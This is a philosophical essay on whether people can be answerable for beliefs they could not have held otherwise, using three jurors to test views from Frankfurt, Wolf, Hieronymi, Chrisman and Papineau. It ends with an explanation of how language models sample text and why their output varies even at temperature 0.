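On this picture, he says, we can "win in a game that we cannot lose in". He thinks the same is true of reasons for belief. A person is required to follow them only if, in her exact circumstances, she can either follow them or fail to, and not by accident. Panagiotou argues that only libertarian free will gives people both options. Since he thinks that knowledge requires rationality and that people do know things, he concludes that they have libertarian free will, whereas Lockie claimed only that people must presuppose they are free.

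If this is right, the careful juror's belief would be neither rational nor irrational in a deterministic world. But the first step is open to question. Suppose a chess website blocks illegal moves. A player who knows the rules moves her bishop diagonally because that is how bishops move, and never finds out that the site would have blocked anything else. She cannot break the rule on this site, but she is still following it. Panagiotou could answer that she was able to *try* an illegal move. In a deterministic world she could not even try, yet as long as she understands the rule and moves as she does because of it, she still seems to be following it. A rule that nobody could break under any conditions would be pointless, but that doesn't mean each person must be able to break it each time she follows it.

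Panagiotou also thinks that causal theories of reasoning make bad reasoning impossible. On such a theory, someone reasons when her beliefs that all whales are mammals and that orcas are whales cause her to believe that orcas are mammals. If a thought counts as reasoning only when good reasons cause it, then a thought with any other cause is not reasoning at all, and so cannot be irrational. This is a good objection to a theory that defines reasoning so narrowly. But a causal theorist can say that people reason when something they *take* to be a reason moves them, whether or not it is a good one. On this view, the prejudiced juror was reasoning badly when she took the defendant's address as a reason to think him guilty.

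### A device that never acts

Frankfurt's examples offer a way to test whether the careful juror must be able to believe otherwise. The neurosurgeon's device would have kept her convinced if she had begun to doubt, but she never did, and it never acted. Removing it would leave every step of her reasoning the same, so it is hard to see how its presence could weaken her reasons or make it unfair to ask for them.

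An incompatibilist can reply that she still had an alternative, because she could have begun to doubt. To remove this alternative, we might suppose the device monitors her brain for an earlier sign that she is about to doubt. Robert Kane and David Widerker raised a dilemma for such examples. If she can doubt only after giving the sign, because earlier states determine her thoughts, an incompatibilist will not agree that she is responsible for them. If earlier states do not determine her thoughts, she might doubt without giving the sign, so she still had an alternative.

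The dilemma is a weaker objection for belief than for action. If the device had acted, the juror would have ended up convinced for no reason, but because of the device and not through a mistake of her own. Her chance of setting it off adds no evidence against the defendant, so it can hardly be what justifies her belief. An incompatibilist may still insist that she needed that chance to be responsible, but must then explain what it contributes.

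Frankfurt also applied his idea to people who do wrong, so he would presumably say something similar about the prejudiced juror. Suppose her device would turn her thoughts back to the defendant's address if she were about to consider the fingerprint. She never considers it, so this device does nothing either. She seems answerable for ignoring the evidence, since she did so by herself. But this criticism implies that she ought to have considered the fingerprint, and with the device in place it seems she couldn't have. Widerker held that Frankfurt might be right about praise but not about blame.

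### Wolf and Nelkin on praise and blame

Susan Wolf thinks that praise and blame have different requirements. She imagines two equally good swimmers on two quiet beaches. Each sees a child struggling in the water, thinks that the child needs help and swims straight out. Only one of them could have stayed on the beach. Wolf thinks they deserve the same praise, because both did the right thing for the right reason. But she would blame a swimmer who stayed on the beach only if that swimmer could have gone.

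The first half of this is even more plausible for belief. A juror who cannot help being convinced by good evidence deserves no less credit than one who could have dismissed it. Wolf doubted that the ability to act against all one's best reasons is worth having, and wrote that the rationality of a person who could do so would hang by "a dangerously thin thread".

Panagiotou thinks freedom requires two-way powers. Magnesium has a one-way power to dissolve in acid, since it always does so under the right conditions. A cook has a two-way power to make omelettes, since it is up to her whether she makes one. The careful juror's response to compelling evidence looks more like the magnesium's power, but a two-way power would be a defect here, because a juror who could see that the evidence was compelling and stay unconvinced would be a worse judge of guilt. The careful juror differs from magnesium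 in that she understands why the fingerprint matters.

Dana Nelkin explains the asymmetry between praise and blame with a single condition. On her view, a person is responsible for an action if and only if she acts with the ability to recognise and act for good reasons. Someone who acts well for good reasons is exercising that ability, so she need not also be able to act badly. But if she is responsible for acting badly, she had the ability and did not exercise it, so she could have done otherwise. Nelkin also appeals to the principle that "ought" implies "can". Blaming a person implies that she ought to have acted differently, and therefore that she could have, whereas praising her implies only that she could do what she did.

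Haji's principle that "ought" implies "able not to" would restore the symmetry. But Nelkin notes that few philosophers treat it as an axiom, and Elzein and Pernu's reply to Lockie counts against it.

Panagiotou replies that Wolf's two swimmers are praiseworthy in different ways. We may admire the swimmer who had no choice, as we might delight in any good thing, but only the other deserves credit for meeting a demand. He adds that people learn from praise whom they can rely on, and that we can't learn from praise of someone who was unable to do wrong how she would behave if she could.

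Whether the point about reliability holds depends on why she was unable to do wrong. If a locked door keeps a thief out of a shop, his staying out does not show that he is honest. But if a juror cannot ignore good evidence because she is so sensitive to it, we have an excellent reason to rely on her. The distinction between kinds of praise may be sound for morality, where the question is whether someone deserves a reward. But a justified belief needs a good basis, which we can ask the believer to give, and it does not have to deserve a reward.

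### Two jurors and two readings of "able"

To see how determinism would affect each juror, we need to distinguish two readings of "able". On the unconditional reading, a person is able to do something only if doing it is consistent with the actual past and the laws of nature. On the dispositional reading, she is able to do it if she has a working capacity to do that sort of thing, even if that capacity may fail on a particular occasion. The table shows the results if answerability requires only the ability to conform.

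| In a deterministic world | Unconditional reading | Dispositional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Careful juror | Able to believe well, because she did. She keeps her credit. | Able to believe well. She keeps her credit. |
| Prejudiced juror | Unable to believe well, because she didn't. She is not at fault. | Able to believe well if she had the capacity and failed to use it. She can be at fault. |

On the unconditional reading, good believers still deserve credit if determinism is true, but bad believers are not at fault. The prejudiced juror's belief is still unjustified, but nobody could say she ought to have reasoned better.

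The unconditional reading has an odd consequence for a jury. Suppose the foreman asks each juror why she thinks the defendant is guilty. If only those who believe well are answerable, the question is fair to the careful juror and unfair to the prejudiced one, but the foreman cannot know which is which until he has heard their answers. If he asks everyone, he treats people as answerable without knowing whether they are. He would also have to withdraw the question whenever the answer was bad, even though a request for reasons is supposed to allow for bad answers.

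### The capacity to get it right

Philip Pettit and Michael Smith proposed a solution in "Freedom in Belief and Desire" (1996). They start from what people assume when they argue about a question. When two jurors try to persuade each other, each assumes that there are standards for answering the question and that the other can recognise and respond to them. Without that assumption, offering evidence would be pointless. If one juror decides that the other has made a mistake, she usually still believes that the other had the capacity to get it right.

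On this view, a person who believes wrongly must have been able to believe otherwise, meaning that she had the capacity to believe rightly. If she believes rightly, she doesn't need the capacity to believe wrongly, as long as she would have believed something else had the evidence called for it. This is close to Wolf's asymmetry, with "able" read dispositionally.

An accountant who has added thousands of columns correctly forgets to carry a 1, and a six-year-old who has not learned to carry writes down the same wrong total. Even if earlier states determined both mistakes, it is natural to say that the accountant could have got it right and the child could not. They differ in what they can do with other columns of figures, and determinism does not remove that difference.

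Getting one other column right would not be enough to show this, since the child might do so by luck. In "Rational Capacities" (2003), Michael Smith argued that saying someone had a capacity she failed to use is a claim about a range of similar situations. The accountant passes this test because she would have got nearly all of them right and the same features of her mind would explain her successes, but the juror with the lesion does not.

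Incompatibilists reply that someone can have a general capacity without being able to use it on a particular occasion. Panagiotou gives the example of a world-class chef who has no ingredients. She still has the general ability to cook, but she lacks the specific ability to cook a meal there and then, and it would be absurd to criticise her for not producing one. If determinism is true, the accountant may be like the chef. She knows how to add, but with her brain in exactly the state it was in, she could not have added that column correctly on that occasion.

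### Which "can" does an obligation require?

The chef example shows that an obligation requires both a general ability and an opportunity to use it. The accountant seems to have had that opportunity, since the figures were in front of her, the light was good and she had plenty of time. Whether she lacked anything else that an obligation requires depends on what "can" means in the principle that "ought" implies "can".

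On a traditional compatibilist answer, which Hume, G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer held in different versions, a person could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she chosen to. This is too weak, because it counts a good swimmer as able to save a drowning child even when a severe phobia of water prevents her from choosing to go in. It also fits belief badly, because people do not normally choose their beliefs. Replacing choice with evidence does not solve the problem. The juror with the lesion would have changed her mind if the evidence had moved her, but she was still unable to change it, because the evidence cannot move her.

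Kadri Vihvelin revised the analysis by treating abilities as bundles of dispositions. A fragile glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break if it falls. Similarly, a person can keep an ability that she fails to show on a given occasion. Panagiotou objects that if Vihvelin does not count choices as things people do, actions will depend on something that merely happens to them. He also objects to all conditional analyses because people are always in particular circumstances. He thinks that asking whether the accountant could have got the sum right means asking whether she could have done so a moment later from exactly the circumstances she was in. Replying that she would have got it right if she had remembered to carry the 1 doesn't answer that question, because it describes someone in different circumstances.

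Panagiotou is right that the reply doesn't show that the same state could have led to a different total, which is impossible by definition in a deterministic world. It is much less obvious that an obligation requires this possibility. An empty kitchen is an obstacle to cooking, but the accountant's forgetting to carry the 1 was the mistake itself, not an obstacle to adding correctly. If a person's circumstances include everything that led to her mistake, then in a deterministic world every mistake counts as an inability, and the principle that "ought" implies "can" excuses far more than it seemed to when we accepted it.

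The excuses people ordinarily accept suggest a standard between general ability and the unconditional reading. On Haji's more moderate definition, a person can do something only if she has the opportunity, is physically and psychologically able to do it, and has enough control that success would not be a fluke. A novice golfer who hits a hole in one is physically able to, but nobody could require her to do it again. The woman with the phobia is psychologically unable to save the child, so she has an excuse. The accountant seems to meet all of these conditions, unless Haji is right about opportunity. Haji thinks determinism deprives people of the opportunity to do otherwise, because something always prevents them from using their skills.

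The incompatibilist argues that obligations require an ability and that determinism takes this ability away, and "can" must have the same sense in both claims. If "can" is read unconditionally, the second claim is true, but the first loses much of its appeal, because nobody thinks that ordinary forgetfulness shows a sum was too hard. If "can" is read in the sense that explains ordinary excuses, the first claim is plausible but the second is doubtful. Haji recognises that his argument would be in trouble if "can" meant only that a person would do something if she chose to.

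Yaffe raised a different problem about timing. A sleeping borrower still has an obligation to return a book, although she cannot return anything while asleep. David Copp replied that a fair requirement must say *when* a person has to act, so the borrower might need to be able to return the book by Friday, not at every moment before then. His reply also applies to the jurors. The prejudiced juror did not need to be able to weigh the evidence at the moment she heard the defendant's address, since she had the rest of the trial to reconsider. An incompatibilist will say that if determinism is true, she could not have reconsidered later either, so timing does not settle the dispute.

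### Do we know that people could have done better?

David Lewis thought there was a simple argument for compatibilism. We know that people are sometimes free, in the sense of being able to do otherwise. But for all we know, determinism is true. So for all we know, people are both free and determined. Lewis concluded that freedom and determinism are compatible. We could argue similarly that we know the accountant could have added correctly, and that we know this without checking whether the laws of nature are deterministic.

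The last step is the hardest to defend, since something can be possible for all we know without being possible. Before chemists discovered what water is made of, people might have said that for all they knew it contained no hydrogen, but there could not be water without hydrogen. Lewis thought the question about freedom was different because chemists needed an empirical discovery to show what water is, whereas philosophers can work out whether freedom is compatible with determinism just by thinking.

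In *Resisting the Epistemic Argument for Compatibilism*, Todd and Rabern defend a reply based on Peter van Inwagen's position. Van Inwagen believes that people are free and that freedom is incompatible with determinism. But he says that if science showed determinism to be true, he would give up incompatibilism and keep his belief in freedom. Fischer calls this unstable flip-flopping. Todd and Rabern think it is principled, and compare van Inwagen to a dualist, who thinks consciousness is something over and above the physical world. The dualist can admit that an oracle might tell her the world is purely physical, and that she would then give up dualism rather than her belief that she is conscious. Todd and Rabern acknowledge that the libertarian still faces the worry that she can rule out determinism without empirical evidence.

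So an incompatibilist can resist Lewis's argument. But van Inwagen's attitude shows how firmly even a leading incompatibilist believes that people can do otherwise. If he learned that determinism was true, he would conclude that this ability does not require an open future. Someone who took the same attitude to the accountant's mistake would still think that she could have got the sum right. Sceptics about free will won't accept this, because they deny that we know people have this ability.

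### Could the prejudiced juror have noticed her mistake?

The accountant is an easy case because her capacity to add clearly extends to the column she got wrong. The prejudiced juror may weigh evidence well when the defendant comes from her own part of town, but she may be unable to do so for this man. Her prejudice could be like either the accountant's lapse or the phobia.

It would help to know how she would have responded if another juror had asked, "But what do you make of the fingerprint?" If she would have stopped to think and seen that the address told her nothing, it is reasonable to say that she had the capacity to weigh the evidence and wasn't using it. If no amount of patient questioning would have got her to consider the evidence on its merits, her prejudice looks more like an incapacity. Most real cases probably fall between these two, and her capacity may itself be a matter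 of degree.

A believer who gets a belief right when prompted may not be able to do so alone. Nobody reflects on every belief, so a responsible believer also needs a sense of when to stop and check, which usually works without deliberate thought. The accountant may feel uneasy about a total that looks too large. The prejudiced juror might reason well once she starts to reflect, but she may never start if her snap judgment doesn't seem suspicious to her. Pettit and Smith's account has to include the ability to notice when a belief needs checking as well as the ability to reason about it.

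Panagiotou allows that a person can be responsible for being unaware of a reason if she was in a position to learn of it and did nothing. This may apply to the prejudiced juror. Her oath and the judge's instructions required her to decide on the evidence, and both gave her an occasion to consider whether she was doing so. If she could have considered this, in the same sense that the accountant could have carried the 1, it is fair to ask her to defend her belief and to criticise her when she cannot.

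An incompatibilist can still object that two jurors might have had the same capacity and the same instructions, and that events before they were born settled which of them would use that capacity. This is a serious objection to punishing the one who failed, since punishment harms her for something she could not, in the strict sense, have avoided. It has less force against asking for her reasons and telling her they are bad, which may get her to use her capacity.

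## Can standards apply to a believer that has no control?

We can't easily find out what the prejudiced juror was able to do, especially if we must first settle whether determinism leaves anyone able to do better. Some philosophers think we can criticise her belief without settling either point. They hold that people ought to believe certain things even though nobody has voluntary control over belief.

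Chrisman (2008), in *Ought to Believe*, explains what such a view has to reconcile. Nobody can decide to believe something just to collect a reward, yet some claims about what people ought to believe seem true, such as the claim that you ought to believe you are reading now. These conflict if "ought" implies "can" and "can" means "can by deciding to".

Chuard and Southwood (2009), in *Epistemic norms without voluntary control*, defend the view that epistemic norms can apply to believers who lack voluntary control over their beliefs. A simple argument for this view is that "can" often doesn't mean "can by deciding to". A healthy adult can digest bread without deciding to. The careful juror can believe that the defendant is guilty because of the fingerprint, since she does believe it for that reason, although she could not believe it for a bribe. So the principle that "ought" implies "can"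 supports requiring that a believer be able to conform to a standard, but requiring voluntary control as well, as Alston did, needs a further argument. Digestion also shows that this ability isn't enough to make someone answerable. We don't ask people to defend how they digest food, so something else must explain why we can ask them to defend their beliefs.

### Teachers, thieves and ideals

Richard Feldman compares believers with teachers, who ought to explain things clearly even if they can't. He calls requirements that come with a role "role oughts". Parents, for example, ought to take care of their children, and cyclists ought to move in certain ways. Feldman thinks everyone has the role of a believer, because everyone forms beliefs in response to experience, and that believers ought to do this right, by following the evidence rather than their wishes or fears.

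Feldman thinks people can fall short in a role without deserving blame. He accepts that blame requires voluntary control, and concludes that people are not blameworthy for failing to meet an obligation to believe something. A true belief can still fail to meet his standard. *Feldman on the Epistemic Value of Truth* quotes his remark that someone "who reasons badly and stumbles onto a truth" does not believe as he ought. The same is true of the prejudiced juror if the defendant did commit the burglary.

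Nobody can resign from being a believer the way a teacher who can't explain anything could resign from teaching. This might seem to help Feldman by explaining why the standards of belief apply to everyone. Chrisman replies that a kleptomaniac may have no choice about being a thief, but it doesn't follow that she ought to steal. Hilary Kornblith similarly argues that a person can perform the role of a slave well or badly, but the standards for performing it have little authority because the role isn't part of any acceptable human ideal.

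Kornblith therefore derives the standards of belief from ideals. He thinks an ideal must account for human capacities, because otherwise it couldn't guide anyone. It would be pointless, for example, to require people to believe every logical consequence of what they already believe. But an ideal doesn't have to fit each individual's abilities. The kleptomaniac ought not to steal even if she can't help it, and a juror ought to consider the fingerprint even if prejudice prevents her.

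This is a sensible way to set a standard, and with it we don't need to find out what the prejudiced juror could have done before saying that she believes badly. But it doesn't distinguish her from the juror with the lesion, since both fall short of the same ideal. Kornblith's proposal is therefore better for assessing beliefs than for deciding who is answerable for them.

Chrisman objects that these comparisons don't explain how a standard can apply to something that *nobody* does at will. Some people can't explain things clearly or refrain from stealing, but people generally can decide to do these things. Even an ideal believer can't decide to believe something for a reward. Altschul, who also criticises Feldman's account, responds to the same difficulty. He holds that people are responsible for the bodily and mental activities that influence their beliefs, but not for the beliefs themselves.

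### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

Chrisman uses a distinction from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars to argue that the standards still apply to beliefs. Sellars separated "rules of action", which concern what a person should do, from "rules of criticism", which concern how something should be. Under rules of criticism, a clock's chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour, the beds at a camp ought to be made every morning, and a patient ought to have lower blood pressure. None of these states is an action, and it makes no sense to offer the chimes a reward for striking on time.

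Chrisman argues that "You ought to believe that the earth is round" is also a rule of criticism. It concerns the state a person ought to be in, so it can be true even though she can't get into that state by deciding to. Unlike a rule of action, a rule of criticism can apply to someone who lacks the concepts needed to follow it, so Chrisman can say that small children, and even some animals, ought to believe certain things.

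Sellars thought that a claim about what ought to be implies a claim about what someone ought to do. Chrisman distinguishes three forms that this could take, all of which allow for more urgent duties:

| What ought to be the case | Who ought to help bring it about |
|---|---|
| The clock's chimes strike on the quarter hour | Whoever is responsible for the clock, if anyone is |
| A child can tie his shoes by the age of four | Someone in particular, such as his guardian |
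| People feel outrage about genocide | Everyone |

Chrisman is inclined to treat belief like tying shoes. If the prejudiced juror believes what she ought not to, other members of her community ought to offer her evidence and arguments. Perhaps her parents and teachers also ought to have taught her better, and she ought to have listened. People can do all of these things voluntarily, so the account still connects the standards of belief with voluntary control, but it doesn't require the believer to have that control over the belief itself.

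Chrisman admits that he has no completely satisfactory explanation of why people should be responsible for one another's beliefs. Requiring that somebody always be responsible also creates a problem. Suppose a hermit with no living relatives concludes from a dream that a certain mushroom is safe, and nobody, including her earlier self, neglected a duty that would have prevented this. She still ought not to have that belief. Chrisman could treat this case like the clock and say that somebody has a duty only if somebody is responsible for the belief. He says this weaker version would also serve his purposes.

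The comparison with clocks shows that an "ought" does not always require control. But criticizing a believer differs from complaining about a clock, and Pamela Hieronymi's account of answerability is one explanation of how.

### Settling a question

Hieronymi's *Responsibility for Believing* (2008) starts from an observation by G. E. M. Anscombe about the question "Why did you do that?" Someone with no money in her pocket can answer "None" when you ask how much she has, but the question doesn't apply to someone who has no pockets. Similarly, someone who stands on a garden hose for no particular reason can say so when you ask why, but the question doesn't apply if she didn't know she was standing on it.

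Hieronymi's explanation is that anyone who asks the question assumes the person had settled, in her own mind, whether to do the thing. Someone who asks a juror "Why do you believe he is guilty?" likewise assumes that she has settled whether he is guilty. She need not have made a decision at any particular moment, because believing that he is guilty is the same thing as having settled that he is. So every believer is answerable for what she believes. Even if she has no reasons for a belief, it is still appropriate to ask what she takes to show that it is true.

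On this account, a person is answerable for her beliefs whether or not she chose them. Her conclusions about what is true, important or worth doing make up what Hieronymi calls moral personality, which other people respond to when they resent or admire her.

Hieronymi also explains why people think they can be responsible only for what is voluntary. We can normally learn something about you from a mess in your kitchen only if you made it on purpose, foresaw it or chose not to clean it up. Voluntary control matters here because it connects the mess with your mind. But your belief that your guests won't care about the mess is already part of your mind, so voluntary control isn't needed to connect the two.

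Hieronymi thinks people can control their beliefs. A person can manage her beliefs as she manages her furniture, for example by taking a pill that makes her forget a friend's betrayal. But she normally controls them just by thinking about the world. When the careful juror thinks about the fingerprint and concludes that the man is guilty, she changes her mind without having to think about her own mind. In *Reflection and Responsibility*, Hieronymi (2013) rejects the common idea that people, unlike simpler creatures, are responsible because they can reflect on themselves and so control what they are like.

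The juror with the lesion presents a difficulty because, if believing something just is having settled the question, she has settled it and seems as answerable as the others. Hieronymi calls beliefs and intentions produced by phobias or hypnosis "difficult terrain" and leaves open what to say about them. The natural solution is to require that a person's answer depend on what she takes to bear on the question. The prejudiced juror meets this condition and the juror with the lesion doesn't. This gives the right results, but it means that settling a question involves more than having a belief.

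### Can people be responsible without being free?

In *Reason Without Freedom* (2000), David Owens argues that responsibility for belief doesn't require the freedom we have in action. He traces the main problems of epistemology, including scepticism, to worries about whether people control their beliefs and are responsible for them. As Chrisman quotes him, Owens held that the function of some norms is "to assess what we are", rather than to guide action or govern the exercise of control.

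Hieronymi agrees with Owens that people can be responsible for their beliefs without believing voluntarily. But Owens rejects the proposal that people have "reflective control" over belief, and concludes that responsibility doesn't require freedom. Hieronymi thinks he rejects only one version of the proposal, and that people do exercise a kind of control over their beliefs in making up their minds.

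Owens and Hieronymi disagree less than they seem to. In the essays he later collected in *Normativity and Control*, Owens argues that belief, intention and action each require a different type of control, so he doesn't treat belief as something that merely happens to people. Both would say that a juror can be unreasonable without having chosen to be. But if norms for belief only assess what people are like, it isn't obvious why the lesion would exempt the juror who has it, since it is now part of what she is like. Hieronymi has a better way to exempt her, by saying that the belief isn't the juror's own answer to the question.

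### How does a believer differ from a clock?

A clock ought to show the right time, though it has no control over its hands. If control doesn't matter, why is it reasonable to ask the juror for her reasons but absurd to ask the clock? The objection is stronger if, as McHugh finds plausible in *Attitudinal Control*, people can be responsible for what they do wherever prescriptive norms sensibly apply. Then either the clock is responsible for being slow, or the "ought" for clocks is not the kind we need for belief.

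Chrisman's distinction doesn't answer this by itself, since he uses the clock to show what the two kinds of "ought" have in common. But in an interview, 3:16 AM's *Metaethical Questions*, he says that what people ought to believe is related to reasons and responsibility, and neither applies to a clock. His account of what other people ought to do also suggests a difference, since they should offer the prejudiced juror evidence but have a slow clock repaired. Evidence can change her belief only if she understands it and sees that it bears on that belief. The juror with the lesion may need something more like a repair.

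Buleandra (2011), in *The Prescriptivity of Conscious Belief*, explains the difference by comparing conscious belief with publicly accepting someone else's claim. Suppose John thinks global warming is a myth because this winter is the coldest on record in his town. Lisa points out that global warming also makes temperatures more variable, so one cold winter doesn't refute it. John should revise his belief or find a better argument. According to Buleandra, consciously believing something commits a person to its truth, just as publicly accepting a claim does. Others can then challenge the person to show that she is entitled to that commitment. A clock makes no commitments, so nobody can challenge it in this way.

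This fits adults who can discuss their beliefs, but Buleandra concludes that the unconscious beliefs he attributes to animals and small children are not subject to norms at all, which seems too strong. If a two-year-old thinks the moon is following her family's car, we can say that she is mistaken and has been misled by how things look, even if she is too young to defend her view. Chrisman is right that standards apply to her belief, though Buleandra may be right that she isn't yet open to the challenges an adult faces.

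### Conforming to a norm and being guided by it

The difference between a clock and a believer is clearer if we separate three relations to a norm. A thing is subject to a norm if the norm applies to it, and it conforms to the norm if it meets the norm's requirements. A norm guides someone only if her sensitivity to it affects what she thinks or does. A stopped clock conforms twice a day to the norm that clocks should show the right time. A clock that corrects itself by radio signal conforms nearly all the time, and its hands respond to something that indicates the time. But the norm doesn't guide this clock, because the clock doesn't take the signal as a reason to think that it is noon.

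The three jurors are all subject to the norm that people should believe only what their evidence supports. In one sense they all conform to it, since they all believe the defendant is guilty and their evidence supports that belief. But only the careful juror bases her belief on that evidence. The prejudiced juror was persuaded by the defendant's address, which is a bad reason. She still differs from the clock and from the juror with the lesion, because she treated something as a reason and we can ask her why.

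It is hard to say how norms guide belief. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss point out that "believe only what is true" can't directly tell a juror whether to believe that the defendant is guilty. To apply the norm, she must already have made up her mind about whether he is guilty. In *There Are No Norms of Belief* (2013), Papineau replies that the norm can still guide people indirectly. Someone who wants to avoid error can adopt rules such as "believe this only if your informants are experts", and can check their expertise before deciding whether they are right.

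Buleandra raises two more problems for the view that explicit norms guide people when they form beliefs. To follow an explicit rule, a person seems to need beliefs already, including beliefs about what the rule requires. And if people can't form beliefs at will, it isn't clear how they could consult a rule and then form the belief it requires.

Both problems disappear if the careful juror doesn't need to consult a rule. The norm guides her because she treats the fingerprint as evidence, even if she has never put the norm into words. This guidance involves no choice between beliefs, and it is possible even if the past determined her thoughts.

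But it is a form of control in Hieronymi's sense. So the clock objection succeeds against the claim that answerability requires no control of any kind, but not against the claim that assessment requires none. It also doesn't show that we can ask for the prejudiced juror's reasons only if she was able to follow the fingerprint evidence. Wolf would require something like that ability before blaming her, but we can ask for her reasons without blaming her.

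### Does belief have norms of its own?

All of these accounts assume that some standards belong to belief itself. Feldman, for example, treats practical, moral and epistemic obligations as distinct, according to lecture notes from UC Davis. Papineau denies that there are any epistemic obligations. He agrees that people often ought to have true beliefs, but thinks the reason is always moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic. Doctors have a moral duty to find out how to cure diseases, and a Tottenham Hotspur fan has a personal reason to know when his team is playing. Similarly, drivers have a moral duty to be careful, but we don't treat this as a separate "automotive" kind of obligation.

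It follows that a false belief sometimes violates no obligation. Papineau thinks you have done nothing wrong if you have a false belief about how many blades of grass are on his lawn, as long as nothing depends on it and you never tell anyone. He also describes John, who has a family history of an untreatable cancer. John feels well, is confident that he doesn't have the disease, and never takes the simple test that would show he does. Papineau sees nothing wrong with John's false belief if knowing the truth would distress him and make no practical difference to anyone.

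People would still call John's belief unjustified. Papineau accepts this, and compares it to calling a chess move weak. Moving your queen may be your best move, but that doesn't mean you ought to make it if you don't care about winning and your opponent would be very upset to lose. When we evaluate beliefs, we similarly assume that avoiding error is valuable, which is usually but not always true. He adds that if John did have a purely epistemic duty to take the test, we would have to ask how much distress fulfilling it would be worth, and there seems to be no way to tell.

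Some philosophers reply that norms are part of what makes a state a belief, so there could be no believers without norms. *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)* (Hanson 2025) defends this view and argues that philosophers have misunderstood it in several ways. On the version Papineau criticises, someone who isn't sensitive to a norm of truth doesn't count as a believer, much as someone who ignores the rules of chess doesn't count as playing it.

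Papineau answers that even if this is how the word "belief" works, it shows only that people have a certain practice, not that they ought always to follow it. He imagines a community of "schmelievers", who have mental states that track the world and guide action as beliefs do, but who recognise no general requirement that these states be true. He doesn't think they do anything wrong by holding a falsehood that would do no harm.

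He grants that human beings may have no choice but to be sensitive to their evidence, and thinks evolution explains why. Beliefs help people get what they want only if those beliefs depend on how things are, not on how people would like them to be. But evolution also makes people blink when something flies towards their eyes. If you could safely win a bet by keeping your eyes open, you might still be unable to stop yourself blinking, but that wouldn't mean you ought to blink.

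This is a strong argument against the claim that every unsupported belief violates a duty. If Papineau is right, Alston's dispute with defenders of the deontological conception rests on a mistake, because there are no purely epistemic duties for anyone to lack control over. "Justified" could still describe how well a belief fits the evidence. The prejudiced juror would still have a duty to weigh the evidence, but it would be a moral duty owed to the defendant. Whether she needed control over her belief to have that duty would be a question about moral obligation in general.

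A believer without control could also be answerable in Hieronymi's sense. If your neighbour says that there are exactly 40,000 blades of grass on her lawn, it makes sense to ask her why she thinks so, even though nothing depends on the number. If she admits that it just came to her, her belief is unjustified. Papineau would deny that she therefore ought to give it up, although he would expect her to find it hard to keep believing it.

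## Could a deterministic language model have answered otherwise?

It is hard to find out whether the prejudiced juror could have believed otherwise, partly because nobody can repeat the trial with her mind as it was at the start. Engineers can do something close to this with a language model. They can run it again on the same text, with everything else in the computer unchanged, and see whether it gives the same answer. They can also change one thing at a time. So we can find out quite precisely what a model could have answered, in several senses of "could", and then ask which sense matters.

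### How a model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training gives the model its weights, a very large set of numbers that normally stay fixed while people use it. The program then continues a text in three steps:

1. It uses the weights to compute a score for every token that could come next.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
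3. A rule picks one token. The program adds it to the text and goes back to the first step.

Suppose we give a model a summary of the burglary trial and ask for a one-word verdict. For simplicity, assume there are only three possible tokens, "guilty" with a score of 2, "innocent" with 1 and "unsure" with 0. Softmax raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. It then divides each result by their total, 11.11, to get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

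The operator can make the probabilities more or less even by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0.

| Temperature | "guilty" | "innocent" | "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0 | Always | Never | Never |

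Sampling divides the scores by the temperature, which is impossible at zero, so "temperature 0" means always choosing the token with the highest score. Some operators also exclude unlikely tokens. Keeping only the top two here excludes "unsure" and gives the other two tokens probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27 at temperature 1.

Above temperature 0, the program samples each token, which means it picks one at random according to the probabilities. It can do this by drawing a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 gives "guilty", one between 0.67 and 0.91 gives "innocent", and anything higher gives "unsure".

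The number usually comes from a formula that computes a series of random-looking numbers from a starting number, the seed. If seed A gives 0.41 first, it will do so every time, and the verdict will always be "guilty". If seed B gives 0.78, the verdict will always be "innocent". The seed is part of the computer's state, so sampling with a seed is as deterministic as temperature 0. If an operator took the numbers from radioactive decay instead, and decay really is a matter of chance, the model would no longer be deterministic, but each verdict would have the same probability as before.

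### Why answers vary even at temperature 0

At temperature 0, a language model doesn't choose words at random, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. In practice it often doesn't, partly because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so a total can depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine might keep the first three digits of a number and replace the rest with zeros. If it adds 6 to 1230, it gets 1236 and stores 1230, and adding another 6 has no effect either. If it adds the two sixes first, it gets 12, and then 1230 + 12 = 1242, which it stores as 1240.

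*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme example. A short program adds four positive numbers and their negatives in 10,000 shuffled orders. The total should be zero every time, but the program gets 102 different totals.

Rounding doesn't explain why the order of the additions would change from one run to the next. Thinking Machines Lab considers a common explanation incomplete. In that explanation, the chip does many additions at once and combines the results in whatever order its processors finish. The lab quotes a version of this from a 2025 paper by Yuan, Li and colleagues. But a chip that multiplies the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time. The lab also points out that a language model normally computes its scores without any operation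 whose result depends on which processor finishes first.

They blame the number of requests the computer is handling. A company that runs a model for many users processes their requests together in batches. In a large batch, each processor can do all the additions for its own share of the requests. With a small batch, this would leave some processors idle, so the software splits a single sum between several of them and then adds up the parts. The split changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding and slightly changes the scores. This can swap the top two scores if they are almost equal.

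Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights are public, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so texts tend to stay different once they diverge.

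He and his colleagues then rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition was the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds with the ordinary software to 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how the developers of SGLang, another program for running language models, built on this method.

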